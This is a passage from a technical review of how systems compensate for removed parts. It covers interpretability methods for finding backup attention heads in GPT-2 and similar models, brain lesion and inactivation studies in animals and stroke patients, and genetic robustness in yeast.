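5. Subtract each candidate's result in step 2 from its result in step 4, and rank the candidates by this growth.

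Writing $z_M$ for the logits after ablating a set $M$, and $S$ for the main set, the score of candidate $u$ is

$$\mathrm{growth}(u) = \mathcal{E}\big(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z_\emptyset - z_{\{u\}}\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in the logits. It is the variance of the change across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts. The method doesn't require the correct answer. With GPT-2 small's name movers as the main set, 141 candidates remain, so the method takes 284 runs per prompt.

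Three idealized candidates show why the method needs both measurements:

| Candidate | Effect with main set present | Effect with main set ablated | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant backup | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Steady contributor | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Irrelevant component | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Identifying a backup component requires measuring its effect both in the intact model and with the main set of components ablated. The first measurement distinguishes it from a steady contributor, and the second distinguishes it from an irrelevant component.

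Gong and colleagues prove that a score based only on a component's activation, ablation effect and gradient cannot always distinguish a backup from an irrelevant component. In their example, the backup is perfectly dormant and the signal has strength $q + (1 - q)\,b$. While the main set is present ($q = 1$), ablating the backup has no effect, and the gradient of the output with respect to $b$ is $1 - q = 0$. A component that affects nothing can have the same three values, so any such score must rank the two equally.

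They also prove that the change in a candidate's effect on the logits equals the sum of all its interaction terms with the main set. For a main set of two components, $s$ and $t$, this sum is

$$I_{us} + I_{ut} + I_{ust}$$

where $I_{ust}$ is the part of the three-way joint effect that the single effects and pairwise interactions don't explain. The method measures the sum directly, without testing each combination.

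#### Recovering the known backups

To test the method, Gong and colleagues checked how highly it ranked the eight documented backup heads. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Ranking by | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablation in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best of four general scores from the intact model | 0.665 |
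| Effect of ablation with the name movers removed | 0.758 |
| Growth | 0.941 |

Only four of the eight heads with the largest growth were documented backups, despite the high AUC. A backup can rank above most of the 141 candidates and still miss the top eight.

The result depended on removing the right heads. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change in the output. When each of the 16 closest matches was used as the main set, the AUC averaged about 0.40. Adding four unrelated heads to the name movers lowered the AUC to 0.74, but using only one of the three name movers still gave 0.94. The main set can therefore be incomplete, but it shouldn't contain many wrong heads.

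Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by ablating the name movers, so using those backups as the reference favours a method that does the same. Gong and colleagues therefore also built a reference set of five weakly contributing heads from the intact model alone, based on where the heads attend and what they copy. Growth found these heads with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

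This control also shows that backups can be found in the intact model by someone who knows what to look for. Ranking heads by how strongly they attend to the correct name identified the documented backups with an AUC of 0.96, and ranking them by how closely their output size varied with that of the name movers gave 0.93. This is consistent with the proof, which covers only three measurements of a single component, not comparisons between components or knowledge of the task.

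### Preventing later components from responding

*Freezing* a component holds it at its output from the undamaged run, so that it can't respond to an ablation. If $m$ is the logit difference, $S$ the ablated set and $X$ the frozen set, the cost of freezing is

$$L(X) = m(\text{ablate } S) - m(\text{ablate } S, \text{ freeze } X)$$

Suppose a backup normally adds 0.2 to the logit difference and adds 0.5 after the ablation. If nothing else responds, freezing the backup at its normal output lowers the logit difference by 0.3, while ablating it too lowers the difference by 0.5. Freezing therefore measures only the backup's response to the ablation, excluding the 0.2 it was already contributing.

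After ablating the name movers, Gong and colleagues froze the eight heads with the largest growth, which lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90. Freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.37. The selected heads therefore account for part of the repair.

But a large drop in performance from freezing a set of heads doesn't show that those heads are backups. Freezing the eight heads whose output size varied most closely with that of the name movers reduced performance by 1.97. Freezing the eight that ranked highest on the best intact-model score reduced it by 1.36, though none of these eight were documented backups. One possible reason is that heads outside the backup group supply about half of the compensation.

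Gong and colleagues also used freezing to test whether growth predicts repair more generally. They ablated four groups of heads in GPT-2 small, using three prompt formats for each, and compared each remaining head's growth with how much worse the model did when that head was frozen. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of the 12 tests but averaged only 0.123 (95% confidence interval 0.047 to 0.201). Group averages ranged from 0.030 for the heads that detect repeated tokens to 0.204 for the name movers. Growth is therefore a weak guide to which heads do the repair when no backups have been documented.

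An experimenter can also freeze the normalization factor, so the remaining contributions keep their original scale. In the search for backup heads, this raised the AUC from 0.941 to 0.983, mostly by reducing the apparent growth of other heads.

#### Path patching

*Path patching* uses freezing to measure one route through a network. Wang and colleagues used it to measure how a head affects a particular later component, the receiver:

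1. Run the original prompt and an alternative prompt, and store the output of every head.
2. Run the original prompt again with the chosen head's output from the alternative prompt. Freeze all other heads, but let the MLP blocks and normalization steps respond. Record the value that the receiver would now take.
3. Run the original prompt once more, changing only the receiver to the recorded value.

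The change in the final output is the head's effect through the receiver, without any other attention head in between. When the receiver is the final residual stream, this comes close to the head's direct effect, but the MLP blocks' outputs can still change and may repair some of the loss.

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) formalizes path patching as a way to state and test claims about where in a network a behaviour arises. But path patching leaves the rest of the network in its normal state, so a dormant backup still appears to do little unless the experimenter ablates the main heads first.

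### Patching in both directions

Activation patching can copy values from a corrupted run into a clean one, called *noising*, or from a clean run into a corrupted one, called *denoising*. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy OR gate to show that the two directions can disagree, and an AND gate reverses the disagreement. In the table, the components output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the experimenter patches only A.

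| Circuit | Effect of noising A | Effect of denoising A | Noising minus denoising |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR gate | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| AND gate | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Adder | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the difference between the two effects is itself an interaction, between the patched component and the signals that reach later layers without passing through it. Let $Y_{mr}$ be the output when the component is in state $m$ and the rest of the network has input $r$, with 1 for clean and 0 for corrupted:

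$$\mathrm{INT} = \underbrace{(Y_{11} - Y_{01})}_{\text{noising}} - \underbrace{(Y_{10} - Y_{00})}_{\text{denoising}}$$

With only two components, this is the earlier interaction term with its sign reversed. A negative value means the component matters less when the rest of the network is working normally.

Denoising and noising can give very different results for the same head. One of GPT-2 small's name movers, head 9 in layer 9, ranked first of 144 heads under denoising, with an average effect of 2.575, but twelfth under noising, with an effect of only 0.294. The heads that detect repeated names had larger effects under noising than under denoising. Restoring one of them alone did almost nothing, partly because the corrupted prompts contained three different names, so there was no repetition to detect. Ranking by denoising left most of these heads out of the top 26, the size of the known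 circuit, while ranking by noising placed one of the known backups 128th.

Using similar prompts makes the interaction smaller. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that its size is at most the product of three quantities: how far the change of prompt moves the component's output, how far it moves the signals that bypass the component, and the maximum curvature of the later computation. In GPT-2 small, the rankings by noising and denoising correlated at 0.996 when the prompts differed only in whether a noun was singular or plural. On IOI, the correlation was 0.919 when the experimenters swapped the two names and 0.509 when they used three unrelated names.

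Patching from a similar prompt can also miss part of the circuit. With swapped names, all four induction heads in the IOI circuit ranked outside the top 26 under noising. The corrupted prompt still contains a repeated name, so patching from it doesn't test whether the heads detect repetition.

#### Classifying connections as gates

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) classify the connections in a circuit by running an automatic circuit search twice, once with noising and once with denoising. Connections that appear only in the noising search belong to AND gates, those that appear only in the denoising search belong to OR gates, and those that appear in both belong to adders.

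They tested these labels on GPT-2 small's IOI circuit by removing one or two connections into the same component. For AND gates, removing two did about as much damage as removing one, and for adders it did clearly more. Removing one connection from an OR gate had little effect, but this follows partly from how the method defines OR connections, which include only those that noising didn't find.

The roles Wang and colleagues had assigned to the heads give some independent support. OR gates received connections almost entirely from heads with the same function, while AND gates typically combined heads with different functions.

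The classification depends on how many connections each search keeps. If noising keeps many more than denoising, some adders are misclassified as AND gates, so Chen and colleagues keep the two numbers about equal. The proportions of the three gates also varied with the search algorithm, which makes them weak evidence about the model. Removing the combined circuit damaged task performance more than removing an equally large circuit found by noising alone, which suggests that the combined circuit included more of the redundant parts. But when run on its own, it reproduced the model's behaviour no better than the noising circuit did.

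#### Backups that denoising can miss

Denoising a component restores the output it had in the clean run. If a backup contributes little in that run, because the main heads are working, restoring its output won't show what it could do without them. Denoising is therefore better at detecting components that already work in parallel than components whose output grows after an ablation.

Only some of GPT-2 small's backup heads seem to take over specifically from the name movers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the effect of noising each backup before and after ablating the name movers. One backup's effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and another switched from harming the task to helping it, with its effect changing from −0.36 to 0.24. But for three of the four backups that most resemble name movers, the effect changed by at most 0.02. These four heads ranked between 4th and 12th under denoising,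 which suggests that they can promote the right name but don't take over specifically from the name movers.

This is in tension with describing all eight heads as backups for the name movers, but not necessarily with the growth that Gong and colleagues measured. They reported an average over the eight heads, which can rise even if several heads don't change. They also set the name movers' outputs to zero, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced them with outputs from another prompt.

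### Ablating whole groups of heads

Groups of heads can interact as strongly as single heads. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that patching the 26 heads of the IOI circuit with values from a corrupted prompt lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while patching all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit help when the circuit is intact, since patching them alone lowered the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit is patched, they push towards the wrong name, and patching them as well raised the logit difference by 1.08.

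In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Richard Wang (2026) chose groups of heads to ablate without first measuring any head's effect. He used a model's weights to calculate how well the directions each head writes match those each later head reads, then grouped strongly connected heads into communities. He ablated the community that contained most of the model's induction heads, which help the model copy text from earlier in the prompt.

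Each test prompt contained 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 tokens again. A model that can copy predicts the repetition much better than the original, and the size of this improvement measures its copying ability. Richard Wang separately mean-ablated the five strongest induction heads, the community without those five, and the whole community. He also ablated random sets with as many heads as the community, some matching its number of heads in each layer and some not. The table shows the percentage of the copying ability that each ablation removed.

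| Model | Heads in community | Five induction heads | Community without them | Whole community | Random, matched by layer | Random, matched by size only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 | 60.8 | 72.9 | 94.7 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 | 4.7 | 75.4 | 93.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-2 large | 184 | 3.6 | 102.0 | 108.5 | 20.3 | 23.9 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 | 63.7 | 100.5 | 101.3 | 97.1 | 63.5 |
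| Pythia-160M | 25 | 60.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 27.4 | 6.9 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 | 41.3 | 96.9 | 97.1 | 90.5 | 2.9 |

The five induction heads accounted for between 3.6% and 63.7% of the copying ability, while the whole community accounted for at least 86.2%. The evidence is strongest for GPT-2 small and medium, where random sets of heads did little damage. In GPT-Neo, random sets did so much damage that the result provides almost no evidence about the community. In Pythia-2.8B, the layer-matched control wasn't independent, because half of its heads came from the community. In GPT-2 large, the community contained a quarter of all heads, and random sets of that size accounted for more than a fifth of the copying ability.

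The interactions in GPT-2 small are more complicated than redundancy. The interaction between the five induction heads and the rest of the community is $94.7 - 60.8 - 72.9 = -39.0$ percentage points. A negative interaction is the pattern of an AND gate, as expected if the induction heads rely on information from the other heads.

The rest of the community, though, has strong internal redundancy. It includes a previous-token head in layer 4, which supplies information to the induction heads. Ablating this head alone removed 1.9% of the copying ability, and ablating the other 24 heads removed 13.5%. Ablating all 25 together removed 72.9%, a positive interaction of 57.5 points over the sum of the separate effects.

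Rushing and Nanda had observed informally that networks don't seem to repair the loss of previous-token and induction heads. But Richard Wang found that removing the previous-token head in GPT-2 small and the five induction heads in GPT-2 medium had only small effects, which shows that other heads can largely replace them. He measured only total effects, so the other heads may have responded to the ablation or may have been doing the same work all along. The second possibility would be an example of the overdetermination that Mueller said nobody had yet demonstrated.

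### The costs of joint ablation

Shortcuts for choosing combinations can also miss redundant components. Many automatic searches remove connections one at a time and keep only those whose removal does damage. In an OR gate, such a search removes the first connection it tests, because the second still works, and then has to keep the second. The resulting circuit contains only half of the gate, and which half depends on the testing order. Conditional co-ablation avoids this but requires the main set in advance, and Gong and colleagues treat finding that set as a separate problem.

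Joint ablations also tend to move a network further from its natural states. Each replacement value can conflict with the values of the components the experimenter left alone, and replacements from different inputs can conflict with each other. Freezing a component creates a conflict by design, because it holds the component at an output it wouldn't produce from its new input.

Such conflicts can look like redundancy. Suppose a normally inactive unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(d - 1.5)$, where $d$ is the number of ablated components, and its output is subtracted from the correct logit. The unit outputs 0 after one ablation and 0.5 after two. The interaction term is then 0.5, although the two components may be unrelated.

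Experimenters can check for an off-distribution effect by ablating other sets of the same size and by changing the replacement value. Gong and colleagues did both for the backup heads. Random sets of the same size showed almost no interaction, and the AUC stayed between 0.941 and 0.974 with zero, mean, resampled and random replacement values. These results and the low AUC for the wrong main sets make an off-distribution effect an unlikely explanation for their main result.

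Damage to unrelated abilities is another warning sign. In GPT-2 small, ablating the five induction heads raised the prediction loss on ordinary text by 0.09 nats (about 9% higher perplexity), and ablating the whole community raised it by 0.51 nats (about 67%). In GPT-2 large, ablating the community raised the loss by 4.8 nats, which multiplies perplexity by more than 100. A model damaged that badly would probably lose its ability to copy even if the ablated heads had no special role in copying.

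## How do brains compensate after damage, and how has that misled lesion studies?

Neuroscientists can disable a brain region permanently by destroying the tissue (a *lesion*) or temporarily by silencing it with a drug, cooling or light (an *inactivation*). The two methods can lead to opposite errors about the same region. Animals usually need days to recover from a lesion before testing, and other tissue can take over in the meantime, so the region may look unimportant. An inactivation leaves less time for this, but the sudden loss of input can cause abnormal activity in connected regions. The silenced region may then seem to perform functions that those regions perform.

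### Recovery after the loss of area MT

The middle temporal area (MT) is part of a monkey's visual cortex, and more than 90% of its neurons respond selectively to the direction of motion. *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) summarizes lesion experiments that Newsome and Paré published in 1988. The monkeys watched a field of dots, some moving together and the rest appearing at random places, and reported the direction of the shared motion. Their threshold was the percentage of dots that had to move together for the monkeys to be right on 82% of trials.

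A single injection of a nerve toxin destroyed 2–3 mm² of MT on one side of a monkey's brain. The next day, the monkey's motion thresholds were 3 to 8 times as high as before in the half of the visual field opposite the lesion, and unchanged in the other half. The monkey needed no more contrast than before to judge the orientation of a stationary pattern, so the lesion had damaged motion perception specifically.

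With daily practice, the monkey returned to its original performance within a week. A first test a month after the lesion would have found nothing wrong. In another monkey, Newsome and Paré destroyed all of MT on one side. That monkey's thresholds stayed permanently higher than before the lesion, but they improved after the first week, so pathways outside MT must have produced some of the recovery.

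Andersen (1988), in *Visual and Visual-Motor Functions of the Posterior Parietal Cortex*, had proposed destroying MT completely to decide between two explanations for recovery after smaller lesions. If thresholds never recovered, the surviving part of MT must have reorganized after those lesions, whereas if they did, parallel pathways must have taken over. The partial recovery is compatible with both contributing.

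How much an animal appears to recover also depends on the task. Andersen describes experiments with Siegel in which small MT lesions raised monkeys' threshold for detecting a simple kind of motion eightfold, but the monkeys recovered in four or five days. After a lesion in one hemisphere, the researchers also tested whether the monkey could recognize a revolving hollow cylinder from the movement of dots. It still couldn't when the experiment ended on day 23. This is a single observation, but it suggests that testing only an easy task can miss a lasting loss.

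The choice of toxin doesn't explain the recovery. Yamasaki and Wurtz (1991), in *Recovery of function after lesions in the superior temporal sulcus*, found that monkeys also regained the ability to follow moving targets after lesions made with a different toxin or an electric current.

### Compensation within a session

Inactivation doesn't always prevent compensation either. In *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018) suppressed small clusters of MT neurons that preferred the same direction, using optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons sensitive to light. Two monkeys judged whether dots moved left or right, with the light on in a random half of trials. On some trials they could also choose a small guaranteed reward, which they did more often when they were less confident.

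Suppression biased the monkeys against the direction that the neurons preferred. Fetsch and colleagues express this bias as the equivalent change in motion strength, in percentage points of dots moving together. They compared early and late trials using ten long sessions, and compared durations using the first 500 trials of all sessions.

| Trials | Shift in choices | Shift in confidence |
|---|---|---|
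| First 500 in a session | −3.5 | −3.8 |
| Later in the session | −0.7 | 0.1 |
| Motion shorter than about 350 ms | −4.7 | −5.7 |
| Longer motion | −0.6 | 0.4 |

The bias nearly disappeared within a session, even though the light reduced the neuron cluster's activity by 28% in early trials and by 40% in later ones. Later stages of processing must therefore have come to rely less on the suppressed neurons.

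The difference between short and long trials is more surprising, because the light suppressed MT equally strongly at the start of both, and nothing at that point indicated how long the trial would last. Some compensation must therefore have begun within a few tenths of a second.

The monkeys probably didn't learn to compensate from rewards, because they earned about 4% more on trials with the light on. Fetsch and colleagues speculate that later brain areas detect the suppressed activity as anomalous and rely on other neurons instead. If so, the unnatural state itself would trigger the compensation.

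The effects were small, and most individual sessions showed no reliable bias when analysed in full. Most analyses used only trials on which activity had fallen by at least 25%, and the effect of duration on choices was only marginally significant. Even so, an experimenter who had tested only long trials would have missed MT's well-established role in judging motion. Not every disturbance leads to such adjustment, since in one monkey's earlier data the bias from electrically stimulating neurons in the same part of the brain stayed stable throughout the session.

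### Diaschisis

The opposite error comes from *diaschisis*, a loss of function in an intact brain region after damage to a connected region. According to *A Discussion of a Case of Paradoxical Ipsilateral Hemiparesis* (2025), the neurologist Constantin von Monakow discussed the idea in 1897, first used the word in 1902 and gave the concept its present form in 1914.

Von Monakow regarded recovery from diaschisis as a passive process. So when a patient or animal improves after a lesion, intact tissue may have taken over the lost region's function, or it may simply have resumed a function of its own that the lesion had interrupted. In the second case, the initial deficit made the damaged region's role look larger than it was.

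Brain imaging of stroke patients often can't separate compensation from fading diaschisis. *Functional reorganization of the contralesional precentral gyrus following acute subcortical ischemic stroke* (2026) examined patients with strokes deep in the brain. Activity in a movement-related area of the undamaged hemisphere fell at first and had recovered significantly after three months. The study links this recovery to both causes, but fading diaschisis alone would return activity towards normal.

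Estimates of how often diaschisis occurs after a stroke vary widely. *Prevalence and Imaging Correlates of Cerebral Diaschisis After Ischemic Stroke* (2025) attributes this to differences in patients, timing, imaging methods and the definition of abnormally low blood flow or metabolism. Low blood flow in a region far from the stroke doesn't by itself show that the region has stopped functioning.

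### Skills that survive a lesion but not a brief silencing

Animal experiments can test the passive explanation directly if they rule out relearning. Andersen had raised the problem of relearning for MT, since monkeys performed thousands of trials before their thresholds recovered. He suggested keeping an animal in the dark for a week after the lesion. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) instead used two learned skills that researchers can keep animals from practicing after a lesion: a timed movement in rats and courtship song in zebra finches.

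The rats had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, to get water. Each had developed its own precise sequence of movements. Earlier work from the same laboratory had shown that rats still performed the skill when first tested 5–10 days after motor cortex lesions.

In five other rats, Otchy and colleagues injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into the motor cortex opposite the preferred paw. The rats' paw movements became disordered and they hit the correct interval much less often. The drug probably reached much less tissue than the lesions destroyed, because larger doses in previous studies had affected about 4–14 mm³, whereas the lesions exceeded 23 mm³.

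The lowest dose of the drug impaired one rat's performance, but when the researchers later destroyed the same rat's motor cortex and tested it ten days afterwards, the skill was intact.

In another five rats, Otchy and colleagues stimulated the motor cortex with light for 50 milliseconds or one second, beginning at the first lever press. This sudden activation disrupted the skill too, although the stimulation produced no visible movement in a resting rat.

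#### Song without Nif

In zebra finches, a region called Nif sends excitatory signals to another called HVC, which neuroscientists believe generates the timing of the song. Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on both sides in five birds. When the birds started singing again two days later, their songs were much as before.

Five other birds received muscimol in Nif on both sides. They typically sang within 20 minutes, but produced variable, unstructured sounds like those of young birds starting to learn or adults without an HVC. The same dose injected 300–500 micrometres above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so the drug leaking into HVC doesn't explain the result. In two birds, a third of the dose inside Nif was enough to degrade the song.

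To see what happened downstream, Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on one side while recording from HVC on the same side. The lesions destroyed more than 80% of Nif in 4 of 11 birds. In these four, HVC's background activity dropped sharply at once, then recovered with a time constant of about 3.4 hours, closing roughly 63% of the gap in that time.

The birds resumed singing after 1.3 hours on average, and some of the first songs were severely degraded. By the second day the song was reliably back to normal. By the third day, HVC's activity during song differed from its original pattern by no more than the normal drift in such recordings. Across all the birds, larger lesions produced larger initial changes in HVC, which suggests that the changes came from losing Nif's input rather than from the electric current used to make the lesions.

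The birds with lesions on both sides sang normally the first time they sang after the lesions, so they can't have relearned their song by practice. The birds with one-sided lesions did sing during their recovery, but the temporal pattern of HVC's activity recovered mostly overnight.

#### How HVC could recover by itself

Otchy and colleagues suggest *homeostatic regulation*, in which neurons adjust their own excitability to keep their activity near its usual level. Suppose that a neuron in HVC fires when its input reaches 10, and that it receives 8 from other HVC neurons and 3 from Nif:

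$$8 + 3 = 11 \geq 10, \qquad 8 + 0 = 8 < 10$$

Without Nif, the neuron doesn't fire and can't activate the neurons after it. If its threshold gradually falls to 8, it fires again, even though nothing has replaced the signal from Nif.

Otchy and colleagues' computer model includes 1,200 neurons in a chain of 80 groups. Removing the input from Nif slowed the activity passing along the chain and often stopped it before the end. Gradually changing any one of the neurons' firing threshold, electrical resistance or connection strength restored the activity. As the model predicted, birds with lesions at first sang more slowly and broke off more of their songs. This supports the explanation, but Otchy and colleagues say they can't rule out other mechanisms. In the rats, they also didn't record from the regions downstream of motor cortex, where the circuit behind the skill is still unknown.

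They call a region *permissive* for a behaviour if its activity is immediately necessary but supplies no essential information, and *instructive* if it supplies information or computation that the rest of the system lacks. On this account, Nif is permissive for singing an already learned song, and motor cortex is permissive for performing the lever skill. The same regions can be instructive at other times. For example, rats need their motor cortex to learn the lever skill.

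#### When a disturbance has no effect, or recovery is incomplete

Not every sudden disturbance of Nif's signals disrupts song. *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences* (2025) describes using light to disturb Nif's nerve endings in HVC for 200 milliseconds at a time. The light changed HVC's activity in anaesthetized birds but had no significant effect on the acoustic measures of song in four singing birds. An earlier attempt to silence Nif with a drug also had no obvious effect in adult birds, though Otchy and colleagues consider that result tentative because the doses were uncertain. The size and duration of a disturbance may determine whether it spreads.

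A circuit can also remain abnormal after behaviour recovers. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* (2023), researchers permanently muted many of the inhibitory neurons in HVC, a brain area songbirds use to sing. The birds' song was disrupted for 30–90 days, then became very similar to the original again. Even then, individual HVC neurons fired less than normal while the birds weren't singing, and one kind of slow rhythm remained unusually strong.

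How complete such a recovery looks depends on what researchers measure. A reviewer of a closely related study, *Resilience of A Learned Motor Behavior After Chronic Disruption of Inhibitory Circuits* (2025), pointed out that it relied mainly on the durations of syllables and gaps. These durations could return to normal while the order of the syllables remained changed.

### Backup from the other hemisphere

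Silencing two regions together can reveal compensation that is otherwise too fast to see. While a mouse plans a movement, neurons in its premotor cortex maintain a pattern of activity that depends on which movement will follow. Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, used light to silence a large part of this area on one side of the brain. The pattern quickly returned, but it did not return when they silenced both sides.

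Li and colleagues conclude that information from the undisturbed hemisphere corrects the disturbed one. They also cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the hemispheres, and found that each side could maintain the activity independently. Silencing only one side could therefore wrongly suggest that the plan is stored somewhere else, when the other hemisphere holds a second copy. It is less clear how this robustness develops. Catherine Wang (2025) has begun to follow the same neurons while mice learn, in *Emergence of robust persistent activity in premotor cortex across learning*.

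When one hemisphere compensates for the other, its neurons can also change what they represent. In *Interhemispherically dynamic representation of an eye movement-related activity in mouse frontal cortex* (2019), researchers used light to suppress frontal cortex on one side. Neurons on the other side then represented eye movements in the direction that the suppressed side normally handles, and helped restore those movements. The light did not damage any tissue, so this recovery can't have depended on the inflammation and regrowth that follow an injury.

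A double intervention fails to reveal a backup if the second target isn't the backup. In mice, disrupting the cerebellum's output disturbs premotor activity, which recovers rapidly when the disruption ends. *Cerebellar Contribution to Preparatory Activity in Motor Neocortex* (2019) found that disrupting both sides of the cerebellum didn't prevent this recovery. The paper suggests that other cortical regions or the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, keep the information needed for recovery.

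Permanent lesions show a similar pattern over longer periods. In a small experiment on monkeys in *Functional reorganisation and recovery following cortical lesions* (2018), a lesion of the left frontal cortex impaired performance on a memory task, but performance improved after about eight weeks. A later lesion on the right side caused a further decline, with only weak recovery. The right hemisphere may have been compensating for the first lesion, but the second recovery may also have been weak because two lesions leave less tissue overall to support it.

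Compensation is clearer in better-understood circuits, such as the one that controls eye movements. Electrically stimulating either the frontal eye field, in the cortex, or the superior colliculus, in the midbrain, makes a monkey move its eyes. According to *Methods matter*, a primer on such techniques, permanently destroying either one impairs these movements only briefly, while destroying both has lasting effects.

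An even more direct test is to silence the suspected backup after the animal has recovered. *Optogenetically stimulating intact rat corticospinal tract post-stroke restores motor control* (2017) reports this test in rats that had regained the ability to grasp after a stroke. Light was used to silence neurons in the undamaged hemisphere whose fibres had formed new connections to the affected side. Grasping got worse again, but the same light had no effect on rats without a stroke. Like conditional co-ablation in a neural network, this comparison shows that the neurons matter more once the usual pathway is gone.

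### When a second lesion restores a lost ability

A second lesion can also improve behaviour. A cat that loses a large part of its visual cortex on one side stops responding to objects in the opposite half of its visual field. In 1966 the neuroscientist James Sprague reported that such cats began to turn towards these objects again after he removed the superior colliculus on the side opposite the cortical damage. This is called the *Sprague effect*.

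The usual explanation is that the colliculus on the same side as the cortical lesion is intact but suppressed. It has lost excitation from the cortex, while inhibition from the opposite side of the midbrain continues. Suppose that it needs a positive total input to work, and that it receives 3 from the eyes, 4 from the cortex and −4 from the opposite side:

| Condition | Total input | Does the cat respond? |
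|---|---|---|
| Intact | $3 + 4 - 4 = 3$ | Yes |
| Cortex removed | $3 - 4 = -1$ | No |
| Cortex and source of inhibition removed | $3$ | Yes |

The cortical lesion alone would suggest that a cat can't turn towards an object without its visual cortex. The second lesion shows that the remaining brain can do this once the inhibition is gone. The loss resembles diaschisis, but it doesn't necessarily resolve within days as it did in the songbirds. A lasting deficit can therefore also lead researchers to overestimate what the missing region did.

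### What lesions still establish

Despite these problems, a lesion can show that a behaviour is possible without a region. Song returned without practice after the loss of Nif, so the information needed to produce it must have been present elsewhere. A short inactivation couldn't have shown this, since it destroyed the song.

A lesion that impairs one ability and spares others is also informative, but it doesn't show how the region contributes. Newsome and colleagues considered that MT might only supply a constant, nonspecific drive to another area that judges motion, so they recorded from MT neurons while monkeys did the task. One neuron's signal was precise enough to detect the direction with 4.4% of the dots moving together, slightly better than the monkey's threshold of 6.1%. Electrically stimulating MT also influenced the monkeys' judgments. Together, these results are much stronger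 evidence than the lesions alone that MT supplies information about direction.

Karl Deisseroth, a pioneer of optogenetics, told Reardon (2015), in *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, that he wasn't surprised by the difference between temporary and permanent manipulations. The brain works on several timescales, so any one manipulation may reveal only part of what is happening. Combining them narrows down the explanations:

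| Sudden silencing | Lasting lesion | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Impairs the behaviour | Impairs it permanently | The region supplies something irreplaceable, or its loss leaves another region suppressed |
| Impairs the behaviour | Recovery without practice | Other regions regain their own function, or a backup takes over spontaneously |
| Impairs the behaviour | Recovery only with practice | Other regions learn to take over |
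| No effect | No effect | The region isn't needed, or a backup responds very quickly |

Behaviour alone can't distinguish between the explanations within each row, so researchers also need to record from connected regions. The strength of a connection doesn't reliably predict what they will find. *Spatiotemporal constraints on optogenetic inactivation in cortical circuits* (2019) notes that silencing premotor cortex on one side of a mouse's brain hardly changes activity on the other side, despite abundant connections. Silencing the thalamus, which also has strong connections to the cortex, makes cortical activity collapse. The study adds that researchers rarely measure these indirect effects.

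Another approach is to avoid abnormal states by stimulating neurons in combinations that the circuit also produces naturally. *Measurement, manipulation and modeling of brain-wide neural population dynamics* (2021) describes efforts to do this, but calls it an emerging challenge. Such stimulation could test what a natural pattern of activity does. But if a region is never silent in normal behaviour, this approach can't show what happens when it falls silent.

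## How do organisms compensate for a deleted gene?

Baker's yeast can survive the loss of most of its roughly 6,000 genes. According to *Power provides protection*, deleting a single gene is lethal for only about a fifth of them, and for about two fifths it has no detectable effect on growth under standard laboratory conditions. Geneticists call this tolerance *genetic robustness* and have four main explanations for it:

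- *Duplicate genes*: a copy or close relative of the gene does similar work.
- *Distributed robustness*: the cell gets the same result by another route, although no part of it is a dedicated backup.
- *Upregulation*: the cell makes more of a related protein after the loss.
- *Untested conditions*: the gene matters, but not in the conditions of the experiment.

More than one compensation mechanism can apply to the same gene. For example, a duplicate gene may be sufficient at its usual level of expression, or only after the cell increases that expression.

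### Duplicate genes

*A direct experimental test of Ohno's hypothesis* (2025) measured how much an extra copy of a gene protects against mutations. The experimenters gave cells one or two copies of a gene for a fluorescent protein, then introduced random mutations. With one copy, 73.7% of the variants lost their fluorescence; with two, 59% did. If each copy fails independently with a probability of 0.74, both fail in $0.74^2 = 55\%$ of cases, which is close to the observed 59%.

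Natural duplicates of a gene rarely stay identical. As long as one copy performs the original function, the other can accumulate mutations, so most duplicates either disappear or take on a different function. Deleting a gene that has a duplicate is still less harmful, on average, than deleting one that has none. But *Substitution as a Mechanism for Genetic Robustness* notes that the similarity of two duplicates' sequences doesn't predict how well one compensates for the loss of the other.

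Two yeast proteins, Hst1 and Sir2, show how duplicates with different functions can still replace each other. Hst1 works with the protein Sum1 to silence genes that yeast needs only when it forms spores. Deleting Hst1 has a much weaker effect on these genes than deleting Sum1, partly because Sir2 takes Hst1's place. *The role of duplications in the evolution of genomes* explains that Sir2 does this only when Hst1 is missing, and reaches the right genes by binding to Sum1 and its partners. A related yeast species that split off before the duplication has a single gene that can replace Hst1 and also interacts with one of Sir2's partners. Sir2 may therefore have kept its ability to replace Hst1 from the ancestor they share.

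Duplicate genes account for only part of yeast's robustness to gene deletion. *Role of Duplicate Genes in Robustness against Deleterious Human Mutations* cites a 2003 finding by Gu and colleagues that duplicates contribute significantly, but yeast can also do without many genes that have no duplicate.

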